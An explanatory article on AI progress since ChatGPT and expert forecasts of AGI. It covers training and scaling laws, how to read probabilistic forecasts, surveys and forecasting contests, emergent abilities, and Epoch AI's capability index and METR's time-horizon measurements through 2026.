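# AI progress since ChatGPT and expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence

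## What are artificial general intelligence and a forecast of its arrival?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether and when anyone will build it. The question became practical for governments and companies after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The language models behind chatbots improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most forecasters had expected, and many AI researchers began to expect human-level AI sooner. Researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders now often publish forecasts of when it will arrive. To understand a forecast, a reader needs to know what kind of machine the forecaster had in mind and exactly what the forecaster claimed about the year, but headlines tend to omit both.

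### Language models and what improves them

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment (a "token") is to come next. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values no programmer chooses by hand.

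Developers find those values by training. They start with random numbers, feed the program passages from an enormous collection of text and have it predict each next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens lowers the average prediction error (the "loss"). The program can pick up some mathematics in the process, because knowing it makes the next line of a proof much easier to predict.

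After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Since 2024 they have added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training procedure strengthens the steps that led to correct answers. The resulting models, called reasoning models, write out long intermediate working before they answer.

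Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. More compute allows a larger model, more text or both, and the prediction error then falls along a fairly smooth curve. The abilities that come with that lower error are much harder to predict.

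More data helps because a large model trained on too little text starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. The kind of data also matters, because models learn some skills better from worked solutions and tested computer code than from ordinary web pages.

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure they offer is the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 every year. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and how the gains vary with model size. Gains in compute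 and algorithms multiply, so ten times the compute with algorithms twice as efficient is equivalent to about twenty times the compute with the old algorithms. Forecasters call this product "effective compute".

How much each input has mattered is a matter of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, run in late 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents estimated how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if only half as much of an input had been available. They estimated the largest loss from halving the fall in the price of computing and the smallest from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress, but thought that all the inputs had contributed substantially. So many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100% that some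 had probably misread the question.

Developers use benchmarks to tell whether a model has improved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which they score models, such as several hundred programming problems with tests that show whether each solution works. Since every model faces the same tasks, developers can compare scores across models and years. But a score is only the share of those tasks that a model got right under particular conditions, and doesn't show how far that performance carries over to ordinary work. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* gave partial evidence on this. OpenAI's economists sorted the tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by company department. Then they checked whether the departments where GPT-5.6 had improved most over GPT-5.5 also shifted more of their requests to the strongest models. They found a loose relationship.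 The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which leaves most of the variation to other causes.

### AGI and its stricter relatives

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), describes AGI as AI that can do almost everything, notes that people define it differently, and mostly uses narrower milestones in its own work. Without a settled definition, nobody can confirm or refute a claim like the one OpenAI made on 3 September 2026, when, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), it announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era".

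The AI Impacts surveys precisely define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The AI Futures Project's main coding milestone is the automated coder.

| Term | What has to be possible | Physical work? | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people | Usually not | Usually none |
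| HLMI | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| Automated coder | AI replaces the entire coding staff of a company that is building AGI | No | Runs on 5% of the company's compute |

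For both HLMI and FAOL, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could arrive while nearly everyone still had a job, because firms had not yet bought the machines or the law forbade them. A machine that did everything better than people but cost ten times their wages would not qualify. Respondents put HLMI and FAOL decades apart, even though the two seem to be almost the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues also note this similarity.

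An AI counts as an automated coder if a present-day AI company could replace all its human coders with the AI and still move as fast as it would with those coders working without AI.

Suppose a system passes this test and writes, tests and repairs all of the company's software. It still could not install the electrical wiring in a new house, one of the 39 specific tasks in the AI Impacts survey, because it cannot do physical work. It is therefore not HLMI, and since "electrician" is an occupation, FAOL has not arrived either. It may not even be AGI, because an automated coder need not be any good at law or at choosing which experiments to run. If its makers extended it to all other desk work, most people would call it AGI, though it still could not wire the house. The AI Futures Project has a milestone close to this extended system, which requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts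 at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

### What a forecaster claims about the year

No forecaster knows the year AGI will arrive, so forecasters can only give a probability distribution over the possible years. The easiest way to write this down is cumulatively, as the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of each year. People usually summarise the resulting curve by three points, which are the years by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10%, 50% (the median) and 90% chance that AGI has arrived.

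Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published such a distribution for the automated coder in December 2025. His 10% point was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90% point 2085. The median is five years after the 10% point but more than fifty years before the 90% point. Forecasts are often lopsided in this way because a technology can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today.

A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. That implies a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045 and a 30% chance that it arrives later this century.

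| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 40% |
| 2046 to 2100 | 30% |
| Not this century | 20% |

A fair report of this forecast would give a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. That takes only a few more words than the headline "AGI in 2045", which is badly wrong. If the 40% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2045 is spread evenly over those fifteen years, each year gets a little under 3%, so the forecaster is about 97% sure that AGI will *not* arrive in 2045. The headline also omits the chance of AGI by 2030, which a government might care about more than the median, and the chance that it does not arrive this century, which leaves the forecast with no 90% point before 2100. Another forecaster with a very different opinion could give 1% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 99%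 by 2060, and get the same headline.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they rest on an assumption. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes events such as a world war or a ban on research. They attached no such assumption to FAOL. An unconditional forecast also has to include the case where the assumption fails. For example, if the chance of AGI by 2045 is 50% without a serious disruption and 20% with one, and the chance of such a disruption is 10%, then the overall chance is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%.

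A subtler condition is "if AGI arrives this century". The invented forecaster gives that an 80% chance, so the median under this condition is the year by which the probability of AGI reaches 40%, half of the 80%. With the same even spread, that is early 2042. The condition moves the median three years earlier, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

### One person's median and a group's

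A group's "median" usually means the middle answer. If five people's own medians are 2030, 2034, 2045, 2070 and 2120, the group's median is 2045. Analysts like this number because extreme answers barely affect it. If the last person changes 2120 to 2500, the group's median stays at 2045, while the average rises from about 2060 to about 2136. But the group's median doesn't show how unsure each person is. Five people who are each nearly certain of a different year can produce the same median as five people who all answer 2045, give or take forty years.

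Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' answers differently. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average crossed 50%.

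That year can differ from the middle answer. Say three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, 50% and 5%. The middle person's median is 2040, so the group's median is also 2040. But the average of the three probabilities is 38%, and the averaged curve will not reach 50% until some years later. The fitted curves are also gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% eventually, so a respondent who believed AGI would never arrive would show up in the average as somebody expecting a very late date.

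### The main models, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it in its input.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3 and free for anyone to try.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that accepted images as well as text.
- September to December 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, initially as a preview. Reasoning models have been at the core of capability gains in the two years since, by OpenAI's own account.
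- November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools several benchmarks into one score, Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at 62 points on a lower one, as the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported.

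## How did the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprise researchers?

Language models improved at mathematics and academic questions much faster than paid forecasters had predicted. Few such written forecasts exist, but they are the best evidence of how surprising the models of 2022 and 2023 were, because people easily misremember what they expected once they know the outcome. The public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because many of its users had never tried a language model before and were reacting to several years of progress at once.

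### What forecasters expected in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest through the prediction platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how far each result was from the central forecast and whether it fell inside the range they had given a 90% chance. The prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark over the four years.

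| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classify small images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

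Both language results fell outside the 90% range, and the forecast for MATH was further off. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to rise to 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. In 2022, AI systems came within two points of the 2025 figure. Steinhardt had found even the 52% hard to believe. Eli Lifland, whose forecast for the automated coder appears above, had published his own prediction for MATH and later called it quite poor. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk later that year, Steinhardt (2022) described the progress as much faster than predicted.

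The size of the miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high. But the comparison with the forecast for 2025 doesn't depend on the exact publication date.

Google built Minerva by combining several known techniques. It trained an existing language model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had the model write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had seen scores only for models used without most of these aids. They could also have looked at how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the test's publication.

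The forecasters may not have been very good, or may not have tried very hard. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark for all four years, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt partly addressed these concerns with a separate forecast, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record who worked without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. He also suspected that most AI researchers would have done worse than the contestants, but he based this only on conversations, since the researchers had not recorded any predictions.

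Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, cites a review of 64 AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The review, completed in July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

Some forecasters adjusted their expectations well after the first results came in, and were not greatly surprised by GPT-4's score on MMLU. In July 2022, Steinhardt and Metaculus users both forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the top score. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

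AI has become much better at mathematics since then. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, it was considering whether that prediction had already failed.

### ChatGPT and the public

ChatGPT was a new way of using an existing model. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with three more questions, as if writing a list. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, makes it far more likely to answer the question.

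OpenAI trained ChatGPT in stages. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several of the model's replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had used the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slightly different data. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that it might reply that it did not know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question.

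Programmers could already get much of this ability from text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had released earlier that week (VentureBeat, 2022). It also used human feedback and could reportedly follow more complex instructions and write longer passages than its predecessor. But ChatGPT was free and as easy to use as text messaging.

A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. John Schulman, who helped to build it, told *MIT Technology Review* that he had expected it to gain a following, but not one this large. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that January that the underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. LeCun was right about the techniques, but the progress the public noticed in December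 2022 was real, even though much of it was two years old. Most people had no reason to follow language models until one became easy to use.

### GPT-4 and its exam results

GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two on exams designed for people and estimates each score's percentile among human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
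| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school mathematics) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4's bar exam result made headlines, but the model did no better than its predecessor in English literature and remained near the bottom in competitive programming. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for these exams, though the model had seen a minority of the questions during training. The company therefore also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

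The estimate that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam was probably too high. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, pointed out that it appeared to be based on the February exam, which many candidates take after failing in July. Compared with people who took the exam in July, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile, which is still a very large gain on GPT-3.5. The difference was less dramatic in everyday use. When OpenAI showed people unlabeled answers from both models to 5,214 real prompts, they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

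A week after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had used an early version of the model for months, and they argued that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. Their evidence came mostly from unusual tasks that they thought the model was unlikely to have memorised. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It managed all of these to some degree. The paper also documents failures, particularly on problems that require planning.

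Critics objected to the method more than to the examples. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that nobody could tell a new solution from a memorized one without knowing what was in the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Outsiders also could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the paper to a public relations pitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Bubeck and colleagues called their own approach subjective and informal. Their paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle a remarkable variety of requests, but it does not measure how reliably GPT-4 handled them. It therefore gives little reason to see GPT-4 as an early case of AGI if AGI means reliable work across most intellectual jobs.

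### Hinton and Bengio change their dates

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. When he left Google in May, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Days later he gave his new estimate as 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

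He based this partly on how the models learn. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different material and then share what they learned by combining the changes to their parameters, which people's brains cannot do. He had long thought of artificial networks as a poor imitation of the brain, but he now suspected that they might learn better than it does.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. Elsewhere that year he gave a range of 5 to 20 years.

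Both men deserve attention because they changed long-held views. But the dates they say they used to expect are recollections, and Hinton's account of his changed between March and May. They also spoke of different milestones, from general-purpose AI to AI smarter than people. LeCun saw the same models and did not change his view as they did. Still, the shift went well beyond a few famous people. The AI Impacts survey's combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier.

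### Why predictable loss did not mean predictable abilities

Some researchers could fairly reply that the improvement itself was no surprise. By 2020 they had found scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as developers increase compute, data and model size. OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers that the developer estimates from smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would cut that term by about 11%. The loss can't fall below c however much compute the developer adds, because no program can predict every word of a text. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss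 accurately.

Researchers can't tell from a language model's loss whether it can pass a bar exam. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made this point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), nine months before ChatGPT's release. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any single skill affects only a tiny part of that text. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

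OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on one test, a set of short programming problems called HumanEval, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

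### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it. Scores stay near random guessing as models grow, then rise steeply. They listed dozens of cases. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. Some training techniques also helped only larger models. Instruction tuning worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved that of a model with 68 billion.

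The most instructive surprise came from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, which showed that they were wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer, gets a point only if every digit is right, and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. Its chance of getting the point is then that probability raised to the fifth power.

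| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first and last columns change steadily, while the middle one seems to jump from almost zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved gradually. When they tested the models on many more sums, even the small ones were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

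This is a strong argument that nothing abrupt need happen inside the model, and Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They had noticed that loss on several emergent tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat, but added that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which the scores would rise. All-or-nothing scoring also has a practical basis. An accountant has no use for a total with four of its five digits right, so for the accountant the ability does arrive suddenly.

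Smooth scoring also helped researchers predict performance less than the 2023 paper had suggested. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of science questions, this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, as a multiple-choice test does, the share fell to about 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

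Multiple-choice results are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 6% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, while a larger model gives them 12% and 15%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. Using a smoother score that takes account of all the probabilities did not restore the lost predictability.

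Other researchers still think some of the jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers but split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, which a harsh scoring rule could not produce. Small models may not be a good guide to large ones, however. In October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that many researchers also use it for an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, even if that ability improves gradually.

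## Has AI progress sped up since ChatGPT?

AI progress sped up in 2024, at least on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and has continued at roughly the faster pace since. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, and the evidence for other kinds of work is much weaker. A single benchmark can't show the change, because a new one is usually too hard for every model at first and too easy for the best models a few years later. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two measures that cover more years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people.

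### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks. Few models have scores on all of them, so a simple average would be misleading. A model tested only on the hardest benchmarks would look worse than a weaker model tested on easy ones.

Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch AI uses a statistical method that suits both cases, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index of the same type:

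expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a larger slope makes the score rise faster with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the real scores. Epoch AI can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on both models' benchmarks.

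On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 on the index should score 12%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and models at 150 and 160 should score 88% and 98%. Each step is ten points on the index, but the last one adds only ten percentage points to the score because there is little left to gain.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 1.22 in the invented example.

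Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about four points higher fifteen months later. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then reached 142.3 within another six months. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on a Russian technology site, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That rate is slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but it covers a different period and was not measured independently.

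Meanwhile, models have gone from low scores to nearly full marks on some benchmarks in less than two years.

| Benchmark | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 6.9%, 2021 | about 95%, September 2024, on 500 of the problems |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | about 10%, January 2025 | 94%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest problems) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

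Epoch AI corrected many of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain. The rise still doesn't prove that progress accelerated, because under the formula scores climb quickly through the middle of the scale even when ability improves steadily. With a slope of 0.2, going from 10% to 94% takes about 25 points of ability. That would take about 20 months at 15 points a year, or about three years at 8 points a year.

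### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR times people with suitable expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own. The human times predicted the agents' success well. In early 2025 the best models almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but rarely completed those that took more than about four hours.

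For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.8, it should complete 83% of 15-minute tasks and 17% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 18 minutes.

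A horizon of one hour refers to tasks that would take a person an hour. The model itself may finish in five minutes, or fail after running all night.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
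| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year. The table uses 207 days for seven months and starts from a horizon of one hour.

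| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 11.5 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 295 hours |

The first result is a day and a half of work, the second a little over a week, and the third more than seven weeks. The forecast therefore depends largely on which year is chosen as the start of the trend.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12. The table's values for the 2025 models predate the correction. The effect on the trend is small because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Over two years of data, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by about four days.

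### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a major revision on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. He takes these figures from the news outlet The Information rather than the original source, but they agree with METR's earlier results. An increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September would be one doubling every four months. A doubling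 time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, also lies between the 131 and 89 days that METR reported in January. The horizon was therefore still growing roughly tenfold a year, with no clear sign that growth was speeding up further.

The models did worse when the work called for judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's researchers scored these evaluations and found none clearly useful. In another task, the models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar set of conceptual arguments and on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

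Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and METR's other work in 2026 shows some of the reasons. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks that determined the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A curve fitted to such tasks can't give a precise estimate for a model that completes nearly all of them. METR considers its measurements on that set unreliable above 16 hours, so it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To replace the set, METR needs people to spend days or weeks on a single task, and experts to mark any work that a program can't check.

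### Does the speed-up survive scrutiny?

Part of the measured speed-up could come from the choice of break date. Analysts who search noisy data for the date that best divides a trend will usually find some difference in growth before and after it. The size of the difference also varies with the method. Comparing METR's doubling times of 207 and 89 days suggests that growth became 2.3 times as fast, whereas Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in the time horizon, starting in October 2024.

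In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the claim more carefully. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight types of curve to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that fit past data but predict poorly. On the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed for acceleration.

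Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This pattern is a single increase in speed rather than continuous acceleration, but several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. The data up to April therefore show that progress became faster, but not whether it will continue to accelerate.

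The early data are also poor. Epoch AI's best estimate for GPT-3.5 is 118.6 on the index, but its range runs from 104 to 122. GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024, scored less than 9 points above the best estimate but 23 points above the bottom of the range. GPT-3.5's true score is unlikely to be that low, but if the models of 2022 were weaker than Epoch AI estimates, progress before 2024 was faster and the later speed-up was smaller.

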